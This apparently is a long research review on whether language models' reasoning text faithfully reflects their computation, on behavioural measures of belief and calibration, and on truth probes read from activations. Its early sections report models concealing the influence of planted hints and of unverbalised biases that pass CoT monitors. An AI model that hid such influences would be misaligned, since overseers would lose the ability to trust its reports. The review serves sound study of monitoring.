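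If editing a reasoning step changes the answer, the step's text affects the answer but may not mean what it appears to mean, as the Catalan programs show. Changing 14 to 15 in the plain list makes the program output 44, as the formula predicts. Changing 24 to 25 in the coded list also makes that program output 44, but the formula applied to the numbers on the page gives 1,024. An edit shows that a step means what it appears to mean only if the answer changes to the one a reader would predict from the edited words.

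Another test is to plant a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and check whether the reasoning text mentions its influence. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) did this with difficult science questions and kept only the cases where the hint changed the answer. The text mentioned the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Text that omits the hint is incomplete as an explanation, but it may still affect the answer. Nwadike and colleagues point out that an unmentioned hint may act through the reasoning text by steering what the model writes.

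Jia and colleagues also describe a more general test, which asks whether information from the prompt P reaches the answer A through the reasoning text C or around it. They require three things of a faithful text:

- **Sufficiency.** The text largely settles the answer, so the uncertainty that remains, H(A | C), is low.
- **Completeness.** Once the text is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
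- **Necessity.** Changing the text changes the answer.

A text can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, if a model copies an answer and then generates a proof, the proof may establish the answer for any reader even though the model never used it. To estimate these properties, the researchers blocked the answer's access to the prompt or to the text, and separately measured how sensitive the answer was to each. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order as the hint test, but the measure of necessity based on blocking ranked them in the opposite order, so a judgment about faithfulness can depend on how it is measured.

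### When the answer settles

Boppana and colleagues studied when models commit to an answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. At many points in each reasoning text, they tried to predict the final answer by using a probe on the model's activations, by interrupting the model and making it answer, and by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and identify which option, if any, the text had indicated.

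On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the reader could. The mismatch was measured as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the text went on. A difference near 0 means the text and the activations reveal the answer at about the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. The difference was therefore smaller on the harder science questions for both models, but only R1's was close to 0.

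In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe assigned over 90% probability to one option before the reasoning began. The text still described a need to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading did not change. On a question about Python, by contrast, R1 first favoured the answer that was correct for an older version of the language. It identified the difference between versions partway through the text, and its written answer and the probe's reading changed at about the same time.

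Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of text performative. That is a strong word, since the model may not be writing for an audience. A person with a firm hunch might also go through the other options before answering, and the reader in this study could name an answer only once the text had indicated one. Still, most of the later text added little to accuracy. On the recall questions, stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's prediction as the answer kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

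R1's text contained 2.0 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per hundred steps when the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 otherwise. The researchers take this as a sign that such moments are genuine. But a ratio of about two to one makes them weak evidence in any single case, and their timing didn't reliably match shifts in the probe's reading.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven sets of problems. At each step, they checked whether the model's internal state already favoured the correct answer and whether the text had stated it. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the text continued after the internal reading had settled. Replacing steps that fell purely into this category barely changed accuracy, while replacing other steps reduced it more.

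Their results on difficulty seem to conflict with those of Boppana and colleagues, because the match was weakest where reasoning text helped most. Much of that association came from one set of planning puzzles. The measure also registers nothing until the text states the answer, but a text can narrow down a puzzle long before then. A low score shows that the text is a poor guide to when the answer formed, but the text may still have helped to form it.

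### Which steps change the outcome

Even when reasoning text affects a model's answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts affect it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give an example from a competition geometry problem in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. The model's text includes a remark that there may be an error in the problem setup and, later, a remark that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look alike, but the first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

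The researchers measured this by restarting the model from each step of a text many times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. A step's importance is the change it makes:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of reaching a given answer from the text so far, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a. With 50 restarts at each step, a step counted as consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of steps met this threshold when the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered mathematics problems.

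Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps. Without special training, even the best of these judges scored only a ninth of the highest score that noise in the measurements would allow. Training helped mostly with texts that ended in a wrong answer. When trained judges chose the 0.5% of steps they considered most important, 55% to 60% of their choices in those texts were consequential, compared with only 8% to 16% in texts that ended in a right answer. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than key insights. All the judges were models, so the study doesn't show how well a mathematician would do.

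Importance in this sense also excludes some logically necessary steps. Suppose a model evaluating a logical expression would work out a certain sub-expression correctly every time. That step scores zero because the model was always going to write it. A reader who marks it as important is right about the logic but can't see where the outcome was still open.

Du and colleagues also planted cues in stories about moral disputes. Adding a cue reduced the share of reasoning texts with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In the other 85% of texts with a cue in the story, even the steps that mentioned the cue did not change the outcome. Such a text can truthfully report the cue's influence even though that influence does not operate through the text.

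### When the task requires the text

Much of the evidence against trusting reasoning text comes from questions that the model could have answered without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that, on such questions, the text can be a rationalisation of an answer the model already has. If the model can't reach the answer without the text, it has to do the computation in the text, where a reader can follow it.

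Several results support relying on the text in such cases. In a replication with 11 models from six families, Dhoot found that models often followed simple hints without saying so. But they followed hints that required computation hardly more often than chance agreement would explain. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that read the reasoning text did far better than monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning was more informative.

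*Necessity protects chain of thought monitoring by prevention*, a post on LessWrong, gives a reason to read the hint results cautiously. It reports that misleading cues almost never changed the answer when the reasoning was necessary. When the reasoning was optional, cues changed the answer up to 41% of the time, and in the worst case one text out of 489 acknowledged the influence. These results show that necessary reasoning resists simple cues. They leave open whether it would reveal a cue's influence, because the cues had almost no influence to reveal.

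Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested exactly that. They had Qwen3-8B choose among ten thyroid diagnoses from patient records, and used cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning text. Then they deleted one item from a record, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model was right. If p₁ is the rate with the item and p₀ the rate without it, the item must have influenced at least this share of the correct diagnoses:

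R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the rate fell from 50% to 40%, R would be 20%. Among the cases where deletion made a clear difference, R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone). The reasoning texts almost never used either item in the reasoning itself, though some may have repeated it from the record.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model wrote its text without regard to sex and took sex into account only at the end. They took texts that the model had generated without the item (sex or the thyroxine entry), added the item at the point where the answer had settled, and had the model answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the writing of the text, which didn't mention it.

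The task required this text, but it would not require a passage about the patient's sex, which could tilt many steps slightly. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to be readable in the text when working it out takes a long stretch of consecutive reasoning. This may be true of a plan with many dependent stages, but not necessarily of a bias. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters and all their tasks were harmless, so we don't yet know how far this applies to misconduct by the strongest models.

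### Whether state can also be a report

Levy and colleagues describe text and state as "completely different kinds of entities" that share the same tokens. The same reasoning text can be both state and a report. In the plain Catalan list, for example, the program needs 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to continue, and anyone who knows the notation can read off its correct intermediate results. Similarly, a pupil doing long division needs the figures on the page, and the teacher can follow them.

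Reasoning text that serves as working state fails as a report only if it also uses a private code or leaves out what the reader wants to know. The thyroid experiment supports the claim that it leaves out some influences. There is much less evidence that the text is in a private code throughout. One reason to doubt it is that models learn language from text in which "14" means fourteen, and a code would take extra work to maintain. Levy and colleagues make a version of this argument themselves. They also leave open whether state can ever be a faithful explanation.

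Reasoning text that serves as working state can be readable without telling anyone anything in Grice's sense. Like the photograph in Grice's example, it can inform a reader without anyone intending it to, provided that the model's answer depends on it and its words keep their ordinary meaning. But it has to contain only what the next step needs, so it may leave out things that matter and that a speaker who wanted to be understood would have a reason to mention.

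Levy and colleagues think that using reasoning text as both working state and explanation creates a conflict, since the tokens that best continue a computation may not be the ones that best describe it. Jia and colleagues' training experiments suggest that the text can serve both purposes to some extent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, using either a standard method or one in which only the reasoning text directly shaped the updates to the model's parameters. The two versions became about equally accurate, and when the researchers later planted wrong hints, both followed them at similar rates. Under standard training, the texts that followed a hint became less likely to reveal it as training went on. With the other method, about 90% of such texts came to reflect the hint at least implicitly.

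## Measuring what a model knows from its behaviour

A model's reasoning text can leave out what influenced its answer, and the answer can be a lucky guess or a concession to an insistent user. Researchers can still learn from these outputs if they treat them as measurements rather than sincere reports. Because an answer depends on both the information the model represents and how the question is asked, researchers test for the same information in several ways and look at where the results differ.

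### Asking about a sentence and reading its probability

A researcher can test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. This is direct probability measurement. She can instead present the same words as the start of a sentence, ask "What word is most likely to come next?", and compare the two probabilities after the question. Hu and Levy (2023) pointed out in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that this second method tests more than grammar, because the model also has to interpret the question and report the result.

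Direct measurement works for whole sentences too. The researcher adds up the log probabilities of the tokens:

log P(s) = Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

She then compares two sentences that differ in one word, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Most other influences on a sentence's probability, such as how common its topic is, affect both sentences equally.

Hu and Levy tested six models, the largest of them from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, on four tasks. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judged single sentences, and picked the better of two sentences. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking them questions. The models' answers agreed less with their probabilities as the questions moved further from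 plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule.

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker manages on a particular occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir argues that a model's failures directly reflect its competence because it doesn't get tired or run out of time. But models' errors can disappear when the prompt includes a few worked examples, which suggests that the question itself caused some of the difficulty.

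Psychologists who study children have the same problem. Infants of six to nine months look towards a named object before they can say its name, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that a test's extra demands would hold back weaker models more than stronger ones. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the models with measuring their probabilities directly. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared the models' freely generated answers with the probabilities the models gave to a fixed set of answers.

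The less demanding method usually gave higher scores, and the gap generally shrank as models got larger, although the trend wasn't statistically significant for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank saw the same pattern when they tested OLMo 7B at ten points during training. A researcher who only asked questions might therefore think an ability had appeared suddenly, when the model already had much of the relevant information and had only just become able to handle the question.

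### What newer models show

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Direct measurement did better than asking the model when models had fewer than 70 billion parameters, and worse when they had 70 billion or more. The two methods often disagreed about individual sentences, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

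Song and colleagues also tested whether models answer such questions by using their own probabilities. If they do, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. The answers contained real information about grammar, but they didn't match the model's own probabilities any better, so the test found no sign that models had special access to those probabilities.

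The order of the options can also hide what a model has learned. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 open models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, with each sentence labelled by a letter, then repeated each question with the sentences swapped. Ten models chose the same letter both times on more than 95% of the pairs.

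The base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B chose the same sentence in both orders for only 19% of the pairs, and it was right on all of those. On the rest it was right in one order and wrong in the other, so asking each question once would have given an accuracy of about 60%. When the researchers averaged its preference over the two orders, it favoured the right sentence 85% of the time, and direct measurement gave 80%.

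The 85% likely reflects knowledge of grammar that the single answers did not show. Babarytskyi and colleagues dismiss it as a by-product of the model's preference for one letter. That seems mistaken, because a steady preference helps the right sentence in one order and hurts it equally in the other, so averaging the two orders cancels it out.

Only four of the 19 models answered consistently enough for a fair comparison of the two methods. Three showed no clear difference between the methods, and the fourth did slightly better under direct measurement.

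Direct measurement can also underestimate what a model knows, because it shows which sentence is more likely to appear in text, and people often write things that grammar books reject. Ukrainians commonly write "poka" for "bye", a borrowing from Russian, and most of the models gave it a higher probability than the standard "buvai". Lapa, a model trained further on Ukrainian text, picked the standard sentence in 99% of all pairs when asked, but gave it the higher probability in only 89%. However, its answers fell just short of the researchers' consistency threshold.

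*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) also questions treating probability as a measure of grammar. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), asking the model gave better results than direct measurement for nearly every model on inferences such as the one from "some of the trains are late" to "not all of them are".

Companies generally don't let outsiders read these probabilities for their commercial models. Researchers therefore can't make the comparison for many of the most widely used models, and have to rely on the models' output.

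### Right answers behind "unsure"

Probabilities can also show what a model represents when it declines to answer. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked nine open models factual questions, told them to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and ranked the candidate tokens for the answer by probability. In one example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also gives a high probability to Olympia, the right answer.

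Hits@k is the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the k most probable tokens. On questions about well-known subjects, Llama 3 8B scored 48% for the top five tokens and 90.5% for the top 100. The 90.5% figure overstates what the model knew. A token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive letters with the answer, which will sometimes happen by chance among 100 tokens. If a question asks for a capital, the top 100 tokens may also include the right city even if the model has no information about which city is the capital.

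A second experiment by Tao and colleagues gives better evidence. They removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens from the candidates, added the most probable remaining token to the prompt, and let the model finish the answer. On the questions about well-known subjects, Llama 3 70B's share of correct answers rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. The other eight models gained between 0.2 and 7.5 percentage points.

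"Unsure" can therefore hide a right answer, but it may still be the best response. The figures include only the right answers gained, not the wrong answers that also replaced "unsure". A model that gives Olympia a 30% chance of being the capital of Washington State has some information about the question and a good reason to express doubt.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

If a model treats a claim as 30% likely, that degree of belief should affect the probability it states, the bets it accepts and the advice it gives. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by inferring a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and using it to predict the others.

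They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. Each case came with 16 prompts:

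- Three asked how likely the event was: as a number, on a five-point scale, and as a choice between ranges.
- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Four said to act if the probability was at least a stated threshold.
- Four offered a bet.
- Four stated how much worse it would be to miss a real case than to act needlessly.

The last twelve prompts came in matching sets. For example, a 20% threshold, a bet that wins four points or loses one, and a missed case four times as bad as a needless test all call for the same decision.

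Smolin and Wilder represent the model's degree of belief in a case by a number z between 0 and 1. They assume that the probabilities the model states scatter around z. For a decision between acting (a = 1) and not acting, they use the formula

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Each decision prompt has its own α and β, which the researchers estimate from the data. They require β to be positive, so a higher z always makes the action more likely. A large β means the model switches sharply from not acting to acting as z rises. The model's decision threshold is the value of z at which it acts half the time, where logit(z) = −α/β.

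With the invented values z = 0.6, α = −1.4 and β = 2, the logit of z is about 0.41, so the right-hand side is −1.4 + 2 × 0.41, or about −0.59. This converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.59), or about 36%. A model with a stated probability of 60% would therefore decline to act nearly two times in three.

This can be coherent, because the decision threshold in the example is about 67%. Suppose the action is a bet that gains one point if won and loses two otherwise. A person who cares only about points should accept it only when the chance of winning is above two thirds, so declining at 60% is right. If the bet gains two points or loses one, declining at 60% is a mistake, or perhaps a sign of caution. The choices would still depend on z in an orderly way, since the same formula has the model acting 4% of the time at z = 0.3 and 95% of the time at z = 0.9. If it acted equally often at both,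 its choices would give no evidence of a degree of belief.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated the parameters on some of the cases and tested them on others. In one test they inferred z from the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions, and in another they did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, which included two versions of GPT-5.6, the predictions ranked a random pair of differing answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions tended to follow z, but only loosely.

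For a harder test, the researchers made α and β the same for all decisions with stated terms, and added the threshold τ that the terms implied:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The researchers could then estimate the parameters from, for example, the threshold and cost prompts in two domains and predict the bets in the third. For the strongest models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy. This test provides the best evidence in the study, because the formula had to work for a kind of decision and a domain that the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

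GPT-5.6 Terra also acted close to the thresholds it was given. The smaller Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were less accurate, and weaker models often required a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

Other experiments have found models acting against their stated beliefs. In *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), models playing a game with hidden information sometimes made moves that did not fit the beliefs they stated, much as gpt-oss-20b walked into walls it had correctly reported. Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions based on a complete description of the case, whereas a long game gives a model many more chances to lose track of what it has reported.

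### Stated confidence as a measurement

Asking 16 questions to measure one belief takes a lot of compute. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive accuracy that all the other answers gave together. For weak models, the share was much smaller.

This is consistent with the many studies that find models overconfident, because those studies compare stated confidence with the truth, while Smolin and Wilder compare it with the model's other answers. If a model says "90%" about claims that are true 70% of the time, and bets accordingly, its number is a good measure of what it treats as likely, even though it is too high. Smolin and Wilder's method can't detect this error, because it uses the model's stated probabilities to set the scale of z.

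ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared stated confidence with the truth for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some of the questions were nearly impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that the answer is right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always says "25%" can expect 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, close to the one human tester's 0.105. Five models scored worse than the guesser.

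A model can score worse than the guesser without being overconfident. For example, a model that always says "70%" and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21. But a model whose stated probabilities match its accuracy can't score above 0.25 on average, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 shows that its stated probabilities were badly wrong.

Calibration also varies with the task. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 97.9% and it got 97.1% of answers right. In the same audit's harder document search, the models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

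When five of the six frontier models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) guessed authors' ages, their confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong. Newer models' confidence was a somewhat better guide to whether they were right when they were detecting AI-generated portraits. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, most models from June 2026 were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, while GPT-5.6-luna, from July, was 12.4 points more confident when it was right.

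Older chatbots didn't learn from their results. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a study in which Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. People in the same study lowered their estimates after doing worse than they expected.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was better at predicting whether they would decline to answer than whether their answers were right. A score based on token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

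Bets can show a model's confidence without anyone asking it for a confidence score. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional coins on their answers. They were right about 99% of the time when they bet at least 40,000 coins, and much less often when they bet only a few.

Models' stated probabilities can also contradict one another. The probabilities of four mutually exclusive answers should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), they added up to between about 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the prompt presented each answer as the user's, and to between 198% and 315% when it presented each answer as the model's own. Because Smolin and Wilder's prompts all concerned the chance of the same event, a model could have done well in their tests while giving kidney disease an 80% chance and its absence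 a 60% chance.

### What successful prediction establishes

Smolin and Wilder take their conditions for belief partly from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). One condition is that z should contain all the information about the event that the model uses in its decisions. Suppose two patients have the same z, but the model screens only the one who turns out to be ill. If this happened often, the model would be using information that z doesn't contain. For the most capable models, this leftover information was under 5% on the researchers' relative measure. Describing each case with two numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

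Interpretationists count a system as having beliefs if that hypothesis predicts its behaviour well enough, so for them this is direct evidence that the strongest models have beliefs. Others can reasonably want more evidence. A simple calculator could estimate a patient's risk of kidney disease from their age and medical history, then compare it with a threshold set by the user. The risk alone would predict the calculator's decision at every threshold, but few people would say that it believed the patient was ill. The language models passed the test in three unrelated domains, working from ordinary written descriptions, which the calculator couldn't do. This shows a far more general ability, but the test doesn't show what inside the model produces it.

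A model's answers can be consistent without being sincere. If a user asked a model to play a doctor who thinks kidney disease is extremely rare, all 16 answers might fit a very low z, but that z would describe the doctor's view.

### Model, persona or conversation

The prompts in the main experiment gave the models no character to play, so the results are equally consistent with a belief held by the trained network or by its default assistant persona. Separating the two would require running the same cases with several personas and checking whether z changed.

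Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's belief holds across conversations or is specific to one. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per domain five separate times, then asked for a probability in five separate copies of each conversation. Answers that followed the same reasoning text were more alike, and differences between the texts typically explained about half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case.

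Other answers from the same conversation therefore usually predicted a decision better than answers from a different conversation about the same case. Answers from a different conversation still did better than chance, as one would expect if training had given the model a lasting tendency to judge the case a certain way. In the main experiment, the model reasoned separately before each of the 16 answers, so z there describes that general tendency, not the state of any one conversation.

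*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found a similar difference. Probabilities collected from separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 100%. Stronger models mostly followed these rules within one dialogue, perhaps partly because a model can read its earlier answers there and keep later ones consistent with them.

That also makes it risky to measure a belief by asking about it in the middle of a conversation. Once the model has output "60%", the figure is part of the text and may influence everything that follows. A researcher can avoid this by asking in a copy of the conversation and letting the original continue without the question.

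## Reading knowledge from a model's activations

Behavioural tests depend partly on how well a model handles the questions. A researcher with access to the network can instead give the model a statement, record its activations and use a probe to tell from them whether the statement is true.

### Building a truth probe

Building one takes four steps:

1. The researcher collects statements whose truth is clear, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru", and labels each one true or false.
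2. She runs each statement through the model and records the activations in one layer at the last token, usually the full stop. Attention in these models brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the last position can draw on the whole statement.
3. She fits the classifier to the labels.
4. She tests it on statements about new topics.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each one computes 4,096 numbers for every token. Researchers often train a probe for each layer and keep the probe that does best on a separate set of questions, as in *LUMOS* (2026).

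Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this formula:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations for a statement, and μ is the average of these lists over the training statements. The probe multiplies each number in h − μ by the corresponding weight in the list w and adds the results. The function σ converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. Statements further along this direction get a higher probability.

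Suppose that a layer computed only two numbers per statement (the values are invented):

| Statement | Activations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 2) | True |
| Lima is in Peru | (1, 2) | True |
| Paris is in Peru | (3, 0) | False |
| Lima is in France | (1, 0) | False |

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) favour choosing the weights by simply subtracting the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. Here that gives (2, 2) − (2, 0) = (0, 2). The first number depends only on the city, so it gets no weight. If "Cairo is in Egypt" has activations (5, 1.8), its second number is 0.8 above the overall average of (2, 1). Its total is therefore 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the probe gives it an 83% chance of being true.

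"Paris is not in Peru" is also true, but suppose its activations are (3, 0.1). The total is 2 × (−0.9) = −1.8, so the probability is only 14%. This would happen if the second number represented how closely the model associates the city with the country. The probe would then be detecting association rather than truth, even though it was right about every training statement and about a new city.

### Finding truth without labels

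Labels come from people, who may not know the answers to the questions that matter most. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore trained a probe to detect truth without labels. They turned each yes-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and the probe gave each text a probability of being true. To stop the probe from just detecting the word "Yes", they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts.

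If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two texts, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand part is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. With this part alone, the probe could assign 50% to every statement. The right-hand part prevents this by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. The formula doesn't use the right answer. It also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

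Across ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled, so they couldn't be used to test whether a probe would do better than a misled model.

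The method's weakness is that other features satisfy the formula just as well. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves this for arbitrary features. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever a question mentions an animal, and do the reverse whenever it doesn't. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one would always be zero, so the probe would get a perfect score without containing any information about the answers. In the paper's experiments, label-free methods sometimes found a prominent feature of this kind instead of knowledge.

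### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark used labels again but tried harder to rule out other features. To find where in the network to look, they first gave LLaMA-2 13B two statements marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced the activations at one token and layer at a time with those from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far the output shifted towards "TRUE". Replacements had an effect at the name of the city, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark thought the end of the statement was the most likely place for information about its truth.

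True and false statements separated clearly in the models' activations, often along similar directions for different topics, though not always. In the 13B model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to those of the form "x is smaller than y", but in the 70B model both separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models develop more abstract representations.

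Negated statements help to show whether the direction tracks truth or the probability of the text, which a language model might also be expected to represent. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.63 among negated statements about cities and −0.89 among negated Spanish translations, so a probe that followed probability would get most of these statements wrong.

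*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how training on next-word prediction can produce a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so telling them apart helps a model predict the next word. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

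Popular opinion is harder to rule out than probability. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that training statements must be uncontroversial so that researchers can label them. Nearly all the true ones are therefore easy to check online and believed by most Westerners, and a probe could be tracking either of those properties instead of truth. Common misconceptions would help separate truth from popular opinion, but not from settled scientific opinion. Researchers would like to know whether a model treats a claim like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" as true, but they can't use it as a test because its label would be disputed.

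### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means being right on questions where the model should have the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. A model trained only on the encyclopedia of an invented world, where Paris is in Peru, might have a state that is coherent, works for every subject and guides its answers, yet is mostly false about the real world. That state would fail the accuracy standard, though it seems natural to say that the model has false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but truth is easier to test. They accept that reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on unusual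 data.

**Coherence** means that readings fit together. A statement and its negation should get opposite readings, and rewording a statement shouldn't change its reading. The state in the toy example could meet the other standards and fail this one. It could be right about simple statements on every subject, and the model could use it to answer simple questions, but it would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same reading.

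Real probes have had this fault. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested classifiers that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell developed in 2023. The classifiers' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the statements contained negations. The choice of layer may partly explain the problem. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers ranked the negated statements well.

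*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) measures incoherence by how far a set of probabilities is from the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. If a model gives kidney disease an 80% chance and its absence 60%, the nearest coherent pair is 60% and 40%. One of the paper's measures doubles the squared changes and adds them, which gives 2 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.2² = 0.16. This equals the first term of the formula that Burns and colleagues used, (0.8 + 0.6 − 1)². Hess and Levine suggest training probes on larger sets of related claims, such as "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". That would exclude more false candidates, but not a complete and consistent fiction.

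**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading works across subjects. A model might use one direction for the truth of statements about geography and an unrelated one for arithmetic. Each direction could meet the standards of accuracy, coherence and use, but a probe trained on geography would not work on arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard partly because researchers want to read beliefs on subjects where they don't have the answers. They accept that a model without uniformity would still track truth in some sense.

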